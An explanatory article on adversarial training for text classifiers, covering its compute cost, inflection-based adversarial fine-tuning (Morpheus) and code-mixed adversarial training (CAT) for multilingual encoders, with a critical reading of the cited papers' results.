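# Adversarial training for text classifiers within a standard step budget, and its effect on language invariance

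## Adversarial training, its cost and language invariance

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more reliable by training it on inputs deliberately altered so that the model gets them wrong. Such an input is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is called a perturbation. The correct label must stay the same, or the example would teach the model something false. Researchers developed the method mainly for image recognition, as a defence against attackers. Those working on text now also use it to raise accuracy on unaltered inputs.

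In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to fit altered inputs into the normal training budget. One is code-mixed adversarial training (CAT), which Tan and Joty (2021) used in *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street* to train a multilingual model on sentences that mix languages. Judging such schemes requires being clear about what "the normal budget" means and what the training is supposed to do to the model.

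### Fine-tuning, steps and passes

Most of the text classifiers in this literature start from a pretrained encoder, a neural network that turns a sentence into vectors (lists of numbers) and has already been trained at length on unlabelled text. These encoders usually derive from BERT, which was trained to fill in masked words. To build a classifier, an engineer adds a small output layer and continues training the whole network on labelled examples. This second, much shorter stage is called fine-tuning.

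Fine-tuning processes the training data in batches. For each batch, the forward computation takes the words and produces predicted labels and a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The backward computation then produces the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. One forward and one backward computation together make a pass. A step is one update of the parameters from one batch, and an epoch uses every training example once, so $n$ examples in batches of $b$ take $n/b$ steps per epoch. *BERT* (2018) recommends batches of 16 or 32 and two to four epochs. With 393,000 examples and batches of 32, an epoch takes about 12,300 steps, and three epochs take about 37,000.

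Ordinary fine-tuning needs exactly one pass per step, so the number of steps equals the number of passes, but in adversarial training the two differ. Step counts are also hard to compare unless the batch size is the same. *RoBERTa* (2019), which describes a more thoroughly trained successor to BERT, equates the computation for a million steps on batches of 256 with that for 31,000 steps on batches of 8,000.

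### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced that goal with one in which an adversary moves first:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

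Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its label, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of the data, $L$ the loss and $\delta$ a perturbation from a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ typically allows each pixel to shift by at most a small $\epsilon$, for instance 8 brightness levels out of 255. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the training, which chooses parameters that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. The objective is still in use, for instance in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

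Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here. It starts from zero or from a random perturbation and repeats

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y))\big)$$

Here the gradient is taken with respect to the input, and the parameters stay fixed. Each PGD step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ then brings any pixel that exceeds the limit back within it. To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly and had no extreme outliers, which suggests but can't prove that other gradient-based attacks would not find inputs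 with much higher loss.

Each round of PGD needs a pass through the entire network, so a training step with a $K$-round attack takes $K+1$ passes, including one for the parameter update, while an ordinary step takes one. With seven rounds, the 37,000-step fine-tuning run above would still take 37,000 steps, but it would need almost 300,000 passes. Shafahi and colleagues report a roughly similar increase in training time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from 780 minutes for ordinary training to 5,418 with seven-round PGD. The ordinarily trained model classified 95.01% of unaltered images correctly (its clean accuracy) and none under a 20-round attack (its robust accuracy). The model trained with PGD had a clean accuracy of 87.25% and a robust accuracy of 45.84%.

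Attacking with a single round reduces the computation to two passes per step. This method long had a poor reputation, and Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed why in *Fast is better than free*. When they started the round from a zero perturbation, the trained model had 0% robust accuracy against a full PGD attack because it had adapted only to the weak attack, a failure they called catastrophic overfitting. A random starting point and a moderately larger step size raised robust accuracy to 46%. Catastrophic overfitting is still a problem, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, keeps the single-round method as a baseline partly to show whether other methods avoid it.

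### Why text is harder than images

PGD needs to change an input by tiny amounts. This is possible with images, where a pixel can be made slightly brighter, but not with words, since no word is one hundredth of the way from "film" to "movie". Researchers have worked around this in two ways, which differ in how much compute they need and in what the training can achieve.

One way to create adversarial examples is to search for substitutes among real words. If a text has $N$ words and each has $M$ possible substitutes, there are $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions. Ten words with five synonyms each already give about 60 million. Attackers therefore use shortcuts, such as replacing the most influential words first, but Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, note that a search can still take tens of thousands of forward passes for one example. They timed TextFooler,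 a widely used substitution attack, at 17,268 seconds for 1,000 film reviews. At that rate, attacking a training set of 20,000 reviews once would take four days, not including training. Their own attack took about a third as long. Substitution can also make the label wrong, because a synonym that fits one context may change the meaning in another.

The other way is to perturb the embeddings, the vectors by which the network represents words internally, instead of the words themselves. Embeddings are continuous, so PGD works on them with little modification. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) introduced this method for text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They offered it only as a regulariser, something that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, because a perturbed vector corresponds to no actual word and an attacker who types text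 has no access to the vectors. On film reviews, every adversarial variant they tried beat every variant with random perturbations of controlled size, because a random direction in a space of so many dimensions barely affects the loss.

Adversarial training usually lowers the clean accuracy of image models, as the CIFAR-10 figures show. For language models, however, *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), which presents an embedding-based scheme, cites earlier work that found gains in both clean accuracy and robustness. This is why the method also interests people who have no attacker to worry about.

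### Four budgets

A claim that adversarial training comes at "no extra cost" can refer to the number of parameter updates, the number of passes, the elapsed time, or the work of preparing the data. A scheme can easily leave one of these unchanged while increasing another. In the table, $S$ is the number of steps in an ordinary run, and all schemes use the same batch size.

| Scheme | Parameter updates | Passes | Preparation before training |
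|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | $S$ | $S$ | none |
| Single-round attack at every step | $S$ | $2S$ | none |
| $K$-round PGD at every step | $S$ | $(K+1)S$ | none |
| "Free" training | $S$ | $S$ | none |
| Altered sentences made in advance | $S$ | $S$ | attacks, translation or word alignment |

Shafahi and colleagues' "free" training computes the gradients for the parameters and the input in a single backward pass, then uses them to update the model and strengthen the perturbation. To let the perturbation build up, they train on the same batch $m$ times in a row and divide the number of epochs by $m$. With $m=8$, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, about as long as ordinary training, and robust accuracy was slightly higher than with seven-step PGD. Clean accuracy was 85.96%, so the method still lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

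Elapsed time depends on hardware, numerical precision and how many epochs a method needs, as well as the number of passes per step. Wong and colleagues sped up both single-round and free training with a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. The single-round method then took 12 minutes and free training took 21, with almost equal robust accuracy, even though the single-round method uses twice as many passes per step.

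The last row of the table covers step-matched schemes, which matter most for what follows. A scheme is step-matched if it uses the same number of training steps as ordinary fine-tuning, however much preparation it needs. CAT is step-matched, but its preparation includes translating the training sentences and aligning them word by word. The step count leaves out this work, which can be worth doing, particularly if many training runs reuse the same data.

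### Multilingual encoders and two kinds of invariance

The multilingual work often uses two encoders. Multilingual BERT (mBERT) has BERT's architecture but was trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages, without translated sentence pairs or language labels. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced XLM-R, which was trained on more than two terabytes of filtered web text in 100 languages. XLM-R has a base version with 270 million parameters and a large version with 550 million.

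Both can do zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, meaning that after fine-tuning on labelled data in one language, usually English, they can classify text in other languages without labelled examples in those languages. The main alternative, translate-train, adds machine translations of the training data. It requires a translation system and can increase the number of training steps, because training on all fifteen language versions of a dataset makes each epoch fifteen times as long.

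Transfer between languages seems to depend little on the words and word fragments they share. K, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* by shifting every character of English into an otherwise unused range. The resulting "Fake-English" kept English grammar but had no written overlap with any other language. Small bilingual models pretrained on Fake-English and one other language transferred nearly as well as those pretrained on real English. Accuracy on an inference task fell from 72.3% to 70.9% for Spanish and from 60.1% to 59.6% for Hindi.

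Language invariance, the property that sentences with the same meaning get the same internal representation in any language, is a more appealing explanation. If an encoder had it, a classifier trained on English vectors would work in every language, because a sentence and its translation would give it the same input. Real encoders are partly invariant. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) took 5,000 translated sentence pairs, computed the average difference between the English and German vectors in mBERT, and shifted each English vector by that amount. In most layers, the nearest German vector was then the correct translation more than half the time. So the two languages occupy separate regions with a similar internal layout, which is enough for a good deal of transfer but is not full invariance.

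The literature on embedding perturbations also speaks of invariance and means something else. Zhu and colleagues measure how far the loss can rise when the input vectors $X$ move by at most $\epsilon$:

$$\Delta L_{\max}(X,\epsilon) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(X+\delta),y) - L(f_\theta(X),y)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model. A small value means that the model is stable in the immediate neighbourhood of a sentence, and this is embedding-space invariance. It has no necessary connection with language. A model that has only ever seen English could be perfectly stable around every English sentence and useless on Hindi. Conversely, an encoder could map translations to the same point and still be jumpy around that point. Evidence for one property is not evidence for the other.

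### The test sets and the lexical-overlap shortcut

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the neutral label). The usual English training set is MNLI (or MultiNLI), which has about 393,000 pairs from several genres of speech and writing. For its multilingual test set, XNLI, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) collected 7,500 new English pairs by the MNLI procedure and had professionals translate them, producing parallel versions in 15 languages.

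In PAWS-X, the model must decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. The dataset covers seven languages, and the sentences in each pair share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing. In XQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the model must mark the span of a paragraph that contains the answer. XQuAD consists of part of the English SQuAD data and professional translations into ten other languages. GLUE is a collection of nine English tasks, including MNLI, with an overall score.

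Inference data have a known weakness. Take the premise "The nurse thanked the pilot" and the hypothesis "The pilot thanked the nurse". The right answer is neutral, as the thanks may have gone only one way. But the two sentences contain exactly the same words, and a model that simply treats shared words as a sign of entailment will get the pair wrong. This is the lexical-overlap shortcut. It survives training because it nearly always pays: McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MNLI training examples in which the shortcut gives the right answer and 261 in which it fails. They then built a test set of cases where it fails. BERT, which did well on MNLI itself, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. (Overlap here is between premise and hypothesis. The Fake-English experiment concerned overlap between languages, which is a separate matter.)

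The shortcut complicates any multilingual result on XNLI. The translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately, so a word that appears in both English sentences may be translated as two different words in Greek or Thai, which reduces the overlap. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) tested the consequences by fine-tuning XLM-R on the original English data and on a machine translation into Finnish, which isn't an XNLI language. XLM-R averaged 81.0% on the XNLI development set with the English data and 83.4% with the Finnish. When native speakers wrote new Spanish hypotheses for Spanish premises, without translation, the advantage disappeared, with scores of 81.0% and 81.1%.

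They concluded that translate-train helps mainly because the model gets used to translated text, and seeing the target language matters much less. The Finnish-trained model also relied less on shared words, scoring 77.8% against 67.3% on an English test designed to expose that reliance. But it was worse at recognising antonyms, 64.3% against 78.4%, so relying less on shared words did not mean better understanding in general.

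A training scheme that puts foreign words into English sentences also breaks up the overlap between premise and hypothesis. If the model's accuracy on XNLI then rises, the cause might be greater language invariance, less reliance on that overlap as a shortcut, familiarity with translated text, or a mixture of these, and XNLI accuracy alone can't separate them. An evaluation of each scheme therefore has to report how the model's representations change and which of the two kinds of invariance was measured. It also has to show that the gains hold on out-of-distribution test sets, which differ from the training data in language, domain or construction.

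## Fine-tuning on sampled inflection errors

Attacking every training example with word substitutions can take days, far more than a normal fine-tuning budget allows. In *It's Morphin' Time!*, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) avoided most of that work by running an attack once on a small set of evaluation data, counting the kinds of change that hurt the model, and then making similar changes at random throughout the training data.

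Morpheus, the attack by Tan and colleagues, targets inflection, the changes in a word's form that mark features such as tense and number ("go", "goes", "went"). Second-language speakers, about two-thirds of all English speakers, often vary these forms, as do speakers of dialects such as African American Vernacular English. Tan and colleagues cared more about fairness than security, since a model that fails on such sentences serves these people worse. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open-weight language models and found that response quality still differed substantially between the least and most fluent English prompts.

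### The Morpheus attack

Morpheus goes through a sentence word by word. At each noun, verb or adjective, it looks up the word's other inflected forms and keeps those with the same part of speech, so the noun "duck" can become "ducks" but not "ducked". It runs the model on the sentence with each form and chooses the one that raises the loss most. Then it moves to the next word, leaving the earlier changes in place. It stops as soon as the model's score on the example reaches zero. If the score is still above zero at the end of the sentence, it tries again in reverse order.

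This greedy search takes little compute. For a sentence with ten eligible words and four alternatives for each, Morpheus tries at most 40 altered versions in each direction, out of almost 9.8 million possible versions, so it may miss the most damaging one. The search needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

Tan and colleagues tested the attack, Morpheus, on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset in which some questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. They used the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers from 0 to 100. In one case, Morpheus changed "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", and BERT's prediction changed from "2018" to no answer.

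*SpanBERT* (2019) introduced the model that was later repaired, a variant of BERT that learns by filling in masked stretches of text. The model's F1 on answerable questions fell from 88.52 to 69.47 under attack. Random inflections lowered it only to 84.88, so most of the drop came from the attack's search for harmful inflections. The F1 of a SpanBERT model trained without unanswerable questions fell much less, from 91.88 to 82.86, which suggests that many of the failures were wrong "no answer" predictions.

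They also attacked Transformer-big, an English-to-French translation model. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 43.16 to 20.57. Here random inflections alone lowered the score to 30.41, more than half of that drop. *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (2026) extends the attack to speech translation by changing the inflections in transcripts and converting the result to speech.

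### Counting inflections and sampling from the counts

Tan and colleagues considered it far too slow to run Morpheus on a whole training set. SQuAD 2.0, for example, has 130,319 training examples, compared with 11,873 development examples for evaluation. Instead, they reused the attacks they had already run on the development set (for translation, the test set). They counted how often each type of inflection, such as plural nouns, past-tense verbs and "-ing" forms, occurred in all the altered examples that had lowered the model's score. They then divided these counts by the total to get a distribution $D$ over inflection types.

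They then went through the training data. For each noun, verb or adjective $w$, they listed the permitted forms $I(w)$ and drew one at random, weighted by $D$. If $t(i)$ is the inflection type of form $i$, the probability of drawing it is

$$P(i \mid w) = \frac{D(t(i))}{\sum_{j \in I(w)} D(t(j))}$$

Suppose plural nouns make up 20% of the counted inflections and singular nouns 10%. The word "team" then becomes "teams" with a probability of two-thirds, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Tan and colleagues made four altered copies of each training example and kept the original. Making the copies requires only a part-of-speech tagger and a table of word forms, and doesn't involve the model.

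The shortcut loses some information. Morpheus may have found that a certain plural was harmful in a certain question, but the counts retain only how often plurals were harmful overall. The copies are sentences with random errors, at frequencies taken from successful attacks. Nobody checks that each copy fools the model, so many are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. The frequencies also depend partly on how the attack works. Tan and colleagues shuffled the list of candidate forms before each search to make the distribution more even and prevent overfitting.

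The counts come from the same questions later used to test the model, but this is probably less of a concern than it sounds, because a dozen or so frequencies contain very little information about individual questions.

### Robustness gained and clean accuracy lost

Tan and colleagues continued training existing models on the enlarged dataset, which they call adversarial fine-tuning. They then ran Morpheus again on the new models, a harder test than reusing the old adversarial examples because Morpheus had tailored those to the old model. After one epoch, SpanBERT's score on answerable questions was 85.17 with the old examples and 82.76 under the new attack.

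| Model and test | Extra training | Clean score | Score under fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, answerable questions (F1) | none | 88.52 | 69.47 |
| | 1 epoch | 86.80 | 82.76 |
| | 4 epochs | 86.15 | 82.92 |
| SpanBERT, all questions (F1) | none | 87.71 | 73.26 |
| | 1 epoch | 86.00 | 82.41 |
| | 4 epochs | 87.08 | 84.71 |
| Transformer-big (BLEU) | none | 43.16 | 20.57 |
| | 1 epoch | 39.84 | 31.43 |
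| | 4 epochs | 40.60 | 30.82 |

One epoch of fine-tuning recovered most of the score that SpanBERT had lost under attack and about half of what the translation model had lost. But SpanBERT's clean score fell by 1.7 points of F1, and the translation model's fell by 3.3 points of BLEU, almost 8% of its original score. Tan and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the method improves robustness "without sacrificing performance on clean data". Salesforce's own summary, *It's Morphin' Time!*, repeats the claim. The results don't support it, and the body of the paper reports both drops. Three more epochs nearly restored SpanBERT's clean score on all questions, but its score on answerable questions fell further. For a service with many second-language users, gaining thirteen points under attack could still be worth losing two on standard English.

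### What one epoch costs

An adversarial epoch covers five times as much data as an ordinary one, so it takes five times as many steps. On SQuAD 2.0 with batches of 32, that is about 20,400 steps instead of 4,070. The usual question-answering recipe in *SpanBERT* is four ordinary epochs, or about 16,300 steps. Adding one adversarial epoch brings the total to 2.25 times that number, and adding four brings it to six times.

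Fine-tuning on sampled inflection errors does not match the step count of standard training, but it still takes little compute for adversarial training. Each step needs only one pass, and the attack runs on a development set one-eleventh the size of the training set. Retraining from the pretrained encoder for four epochs on the enlarged data would take as long as 20 ordinary epochs, and Tan and colleagues found that retraining SpanBERT adversarially gave no better results.

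Fine-tuning on less data would save steps, but it reduced translation quality. Transformer-big had a clean BLEU of 40.60 when fine-tuned on the full training set, 36.59 on a quarter of it, and 30.90 on a twentieth. Tan and Joty later used the sampling idea for CAT but set the number of copies to keep the step count fixed.

The extra steps also make the results harder to interpret. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) repeated adversarial fine-tuning on the base version of BERT in a follow-up paper, *Mind Your Inflections!*, and this time clean scores went up. F1 on answerable questions rose from 74.58 to 79.07, and accuracy on MNLI rose from 83.44% to 83.86%. They attribute the gains to the larger number of updates, which seems plausible. If so, the original BERT model had not finished learning, and more training on unaltered data might have produced much of the same gain. Separating the effect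 of the extra steps from that of the adversarial examples would have required training the same model for the same number of extra steps on clean data only.

### Whether the weighting helps

Sampling from the adversarial distribution is the distinctive part of the method, so it matters whether it beats choosing inflections uniformly at random. Tan and colleagues compared the two on SpanBERT, and the results point in opposite directions:

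| Sampling | Answerable, clean | Answerable, old adversaries | All questions, clean | All questions, old adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 86.80 | 85.17 | 86.00 | 84.72 |
| Uniform | 84.52 | 83.15 | 87.12 | 86.03 |

The main text mentions only that weighted sampling helped on answerable questions. Across all questions, uniform sampling scored more than a point higher on both clean and attacked data. Roughly half of the development questions are unanswerable, so the clean scores imply an F1 on those questions of about 85 with weighted sampling and about 90 with uniform sampling. The choice of sampling seems to have changed how readily the model predicts "no answer", which is separate from how well it handles unusual inflections.

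The comparison also used only the old adversarial examples. On both sets of questions, the uniformly trained model dropped slightly less from its clean score than the weighted model did. Without a new attack on the uniformly trained model, there is little reason to think the adversarial distribution itself made SpanBERT more robust, and random inflection errors of any kind may have been enough.

### How natural the altered sentences are

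Tan and colleagues checked whether Morpheus produces plausible sentences that keep their original meaning. Three crowdworkers reviewed each of 130 damaging adversarial examples from each dataset, judging who could have written the sentence and how likely it was to mean the same as the original.

Workers from an unrestricted group judged that no human could have written the sentence in only 6% of their ratings of the SQuAD examples, and that the meaning had probably changed in 7%. For native speakers of American English, the figures were 14% and 16%. Nearly half of the implausible cases involved changing "is" or "are" to "am" or "been". The task's wording may have made the ratings more generous, because Tan and colleagues deliberately included second-language speakers and beginners among the possible writers.

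More importantly, the workers rated Morpheus's output, not the sampled sentences used for training. Morpheus changes a word only if that raises the loss, while the sampling procedure redraws every noun, verb and adjective, so the training sentences could easily be less natural than the ones the workers saw.

Later work gives some reason for caution about synthetic errors in general. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of rules that also changed articles, word order and vocabulary. GPT-5.2's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 96.8% to between 71.7% and 87.4%, depending on which first language the rules imitated. But when people checked a sample of altered prompts from six benchmarks, only 60% to 73% had kept both their meaning and the key information. Some of the lost accuracy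 may therefore come from damaged questions.

### Treating the symptom

Tan and colleagues raised two objections to their own method. The first is that Morpheus finds the errors that fool a model, which are not necessarily the errors that people make. The sampling step partly addresses this because, as Salesforce points out, a developer could replace the adversarial distribution with one for a particular dialect. The second is that adversarial fine-tuning is like curing a symptom without treating its cause, since a developer would have to repeat it for every new dataset.

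*Mind Your Inflections!* proposes Base-Inflection Encoding, which handles inflection errors in the tokeniser, the component that splits text into the units a model reads. It replaces each inflected noun, verb or adjective with its base form and a separate symbol for the inflection, so "took" becomes "take" plus a past-tense marker. If a writer uses the wrong tense, only the marker changes. The developer fine-tunes on the usual data and for the usual number of steps, though the sequences are generally up to 13% longer.

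With this encoding, BERT's accuracy on MNLI under attack rose from 58.70% to 76.11%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.44% to 83.01%. On MNLI examples from genres absent from the training data, its accuracy under attack was 76.64%, slightly above the 75.77% for adversarial fine-tuning. On familiar genres, Tan and colleagues report 83.87% under attack for adversarial fine-tuning, and they conclude that its benefits carry over poorly to new genres. But 83.87% is higher than the same model's clean accuracy of 83.86%. An attack that keeps only changes that raise the loss should almost never improve accuracy, so the number may be a misprint.

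The encoding only partly resolves the objection. It removes the need for altered training data, but it depends on a part-of-speech tagger that sometimes makes mistakes on non-standard sentences, and it does not address differences in word order or vocabulary. The evidence on real dialects is also weaker than it looks. On interviews with African American speakers, the encoding lowered BERT's pseudo-perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts hidden words, from 13.92 to 9.84, but the total log-likelihood was marginally worse. Pseudo-perplexity fell because the encoding adds about 15% more tokens and the measure averages over them. Tan and colleagues argue that using the original word count would penalise the encoding unfairly, but with that count the score would be about 13.99, slightly worse than without the encoding.

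The tokeniser alone doesn't seem to be the root cause either. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) made nine language models read text character by character instead of in word fragments. The accuracy gap between standard and African American English widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. Yang swapped the tokeniser only after training, so this isn't a direct test of Base-Inflection Encoding, which BERT learned to use during fine-tuning. The result still suggests that much of the problem is in the weights, and that a better way of splitting words may not fix it.

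## How code-mixed adversarial training keeps the step count fixed

Tan and Joty developed code-mixed adversarial training (CAT) in response to two of their own attacks, Polygloss and Bumblebee. As in earlier fine-tuning on inflection errors, they sampled alterations from attack statistics, but this time the alterations were words from other languages. The earlier fine-tuning made each epoch five times as long. For CAT, they chose the number of altered copies of the training examples so that training takes no more steps than usual.

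Both attacks imitate code-mixing, which is common in casual speech and text messages in places such as Singapore and Papua New Guinea. Speakers insert words from one language, the embedded language, into a sentence whose grammar usually comes from another, the matrix language, as in "The man que vino ayer wants to buy un carro nuevo". Tan and Joty use English as the matrix language. Most people who code-mix combine two languages, but the attacks can draw on fourteen or more embedded languages at once.

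### Polygloss and Bumblebee

Each attack looks for the mixed sentence on which the model does worst:

$$x' = \arg\max_{x_c \in X} \mathcal{L}(y, \mathcal{M}(x_c))$$

Here $X$ is the set of mixed versions of a sentence $x$, $y$ is the correct label, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss. The search moves through the sentence and keeps the most damaging partly altered versions. In the main experiments it keeps only one, so it is a greedy search like Morpheus. It needs the model's outputs but not its gradients.

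Polygloss replaces single words with translations from bilingual dictionaries. A dictionary lists every sense of a word, so for "bank" in "She sat on the bank of the river", a French dictionary would offer both "banque" (a financial bank) and "rive" (a riverbank). Polygloss therefore translates the whole sentence and keeps only candidates that appear in the translation, in this case "rive". The filter needs no sense-tagged data, but it leaves only about one candidate per language for each word.

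On a 13-language version of XNLI, filtered Polygloss lowered the accuracy of XLM-R large from 81.10% to 28.28%, and unfiltered Polygloss lowered it to 6.06%. To test whether the unfiltered attack was stronger only because it used words in the wrong sense, Tan and Joty gave the filtered attack more candidates by adding 18 machine-translated languages, and accuracy fell to 8.76%. A filtered attack can therefore be strong if it has many candidates, although some of the unfiltered attack's successes may still have come from mistranslated words.

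Bumblebee replaces phrases and needs no dictionary. It translates the sentence, works out which words correspond, and takes its replacements directly from the translation. For the matching it uses a tool by Jalili Sabet, Dufter and colleagues (2020), described in *SimAlign*, which runs both sentences through a multilingual encoder and compares every word vector in one with every word vector in the other. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between word $i$ and word $j$, the tool's Match method chooses the links $A_{ij}$ (1 for a link, 0 for none) with the highest total similarity:

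$$A^* = \arg\max_{A} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij} S_{ij}$$

Each word may have at most one link, and the method keeps adding links until no more are possible. Neighbouring words linked to neighbouring words in the translation then form a phrase pair.

To keep its sentences readable, Bumblebee also rejects any replacement that comes from the same language as the previous word and would break up the current phrase. Such breaks tend to happen when the two languages order their words differently. This rule weakens the attack. On the 13-language test, XLM-R large scored 11.31% with the rule and 5.22% without it.

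The word matching is sometimes wrong. When Jalili Sabet and colleagues tested Match with mBERT's vectors, 78% of its links were correct for English and German but only 67% for English and Hindi. Tan and Joty, who used XLM-R base for the vectors, noticed that their aligner often linked the English "the" to a Chinese possessive particle. A wrong link can change a sentence's meaning, and the original label may then be incorrect. Tan and Joty acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that Bumblebee preserves meaning.

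### Searched and random mixing

Tan and Joty also replaced phrases at random, averaging the results over five runs, to separate the effect of the search from the effect of mixing itself. The table gives accuracy on the standard 15-language XNLI test set.

| Model | Unaltered | Random mixing | Bumblebee |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 79.85 | 75.04 | 8.18 |
| XLM-R base | 74.06 | 65.19 | 3.53 |
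| mBERT | 65.66 | 59.17 | 4.45 |

Random mixing lowered XLM-R large's score by about 5 points, and Bumblebee lowered it by almost 72. The score under Bumblebee is below the 33% or so expected from guessing among the three labels, so the attack finds mixtures that lead the model to a wrong answer rather than just confusing it. The 5-point drop slightly understates the harm from random mixing, because the unaltered score averages all fifteen languages, while the mixed sentences start out in English, usually the model's best language.

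The attack's strength depends heavily on how many languages it can use. With Swahili alone, it succeeded on 48.52% of the examples that XLM-R base would otherwise get right. Adding French and Spanish raised the success rate to 75.73%, whereas tripling the number of versions kept during the search raised it only to 49.67%. The 8.18% is therefore a worst case that few real speakers could produce.

Bumblebee keeps each language in its own script, but many people write Hindi words in Latin letters when they mix them with English, which is harder for the model. When the attack used only English and Hindi, XLM-R large scored 61.35% with Hindi in its own script and 41.97% with Hindi in Latin letters. The attack also works on question answering, where altering only the questions in XQuAD lowered the F1 score of XLM-R large from 75.64 to 35.32.

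Newer language models still lose accuracy on mixed text, though the drop is usually closer to the random baseline's than to Bumblebee's. *CodeMixBench* (2025) reports drops of 2.63 points for Chinese-English text and 14.83 points for Tamil-English text. In *Lost in the Mix* (2025), the accuracy of a small Llama model fell from 0.54 to between 0.47 and 0.50 when foreign nouns replaced English ones. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) reports an average loss of about 11% on mixed-language questions. However, in *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (2025), some models that were weak on English pairs improved when the hypothesis was in another language.

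### Building the mixed copies

CAT uses Bumblebee's translation and alignment steps but leaves out the search. It begins with the successful adversarial examples from an earlier attack. If $l_i$ is the number of replacements in those examples that came from language $i$, then the language's weight is

$$f_i = \frac{l_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{|\mathbb{L}|} l_j}$$

where $\mathbb{L}$ is the set of embedded languages. CAT then processes each training example as follows:

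1. Draw $n$ languages at random, using the weights $f_i$.
2. Translate the example into those languages.
3. Align each translation with the English and extract matching phrases.
4. Go through the English phrases and replace each with probability $\rho$, choosing at random from its translations.
5. Repeat the fourth step until there are $k$ copies, all with the original label.

Tan and Joty set $n=2$, $\rho=0.5$ and $k=9$. Lower values of $n$ and $\rho$ give more natural sentences, and a lower $n$ also means fewer alignments. For natural language inference, $n$ applies to each sentence separately, so the premise and hypothesis of a pair can contain different languages.

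Suppose the earlier attack's successes contain 500 Swahili replacements, 300 French and 200 German. The weights are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Take the premise "The children are playing in the garden" and the hypothesis "The children are outside", with the label entailment. Suppose CAT draws French and German for the premise, which happens about 16% of the time if the two languages must differ. The translations are "Les enfants jouent dans le jardin" and "Die Kinder spielen im Garten", and the alignment gives three phrases:

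| English | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| The children | Les enfants | Die Kinder |
| are playing | jouent | spielen |
| in the garden | dans le jardin | im Garten |

CAT then replaces each phrase independently with probability 0.5. One copy might replace the first and third phrases, giving "Les enfants are playing im Garten". Another might replace only the second, giving "The children spielen in the garden". With three options per phrase, the premise has 27 possible versions, including the original. All three phrases stay in English with probability $0.5^3$, or one in eight, so on average about one of the nine copies has an unaltered premise. The hypothesis goes through the same process with its own languages, and the label remains entailment.

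Salesforce's patent on the method, *Systems and methods for code-mixing adversarial training*, describes a slightly different procedure that draws new languages for every copy, so the nine copies of the premise could together contain many languages instead of two. That would add variety but require more alignments. In the paper's version, each example needs one round of translation and alignment, which all nine copies share.

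### The step budget

Tan and Joty normally fine-tuned XLM-R base for ten epochs on MNLI's 392,702 examples, in batches of 64. An epoch takes $392{,}702/64$, or about 6,136 steps, and ten take about 61,360. If they had added nine mixed copies of every example and still trained for ten epochs, the run would have taken about 613,600 steps.

Instead, they trained for a single epoch on the enlarged dataset. With $N$ original examples, batches of $b$ and an ordinary schedule of $E$ epochs, the two runs have the same length when

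$$\frac{(k+1)N}{b} = \frac{EN}{b}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = E-1$$

Ten epochs therefore allow nine copies. The enlarged dataset has 3,927,020 examples, and one epoch over it still takes about 61,360 steps, which Tan and Joty round to 60,000. Each step needs only one pass, as in ordinary fine-tuning, so the total number of passes is also the same.

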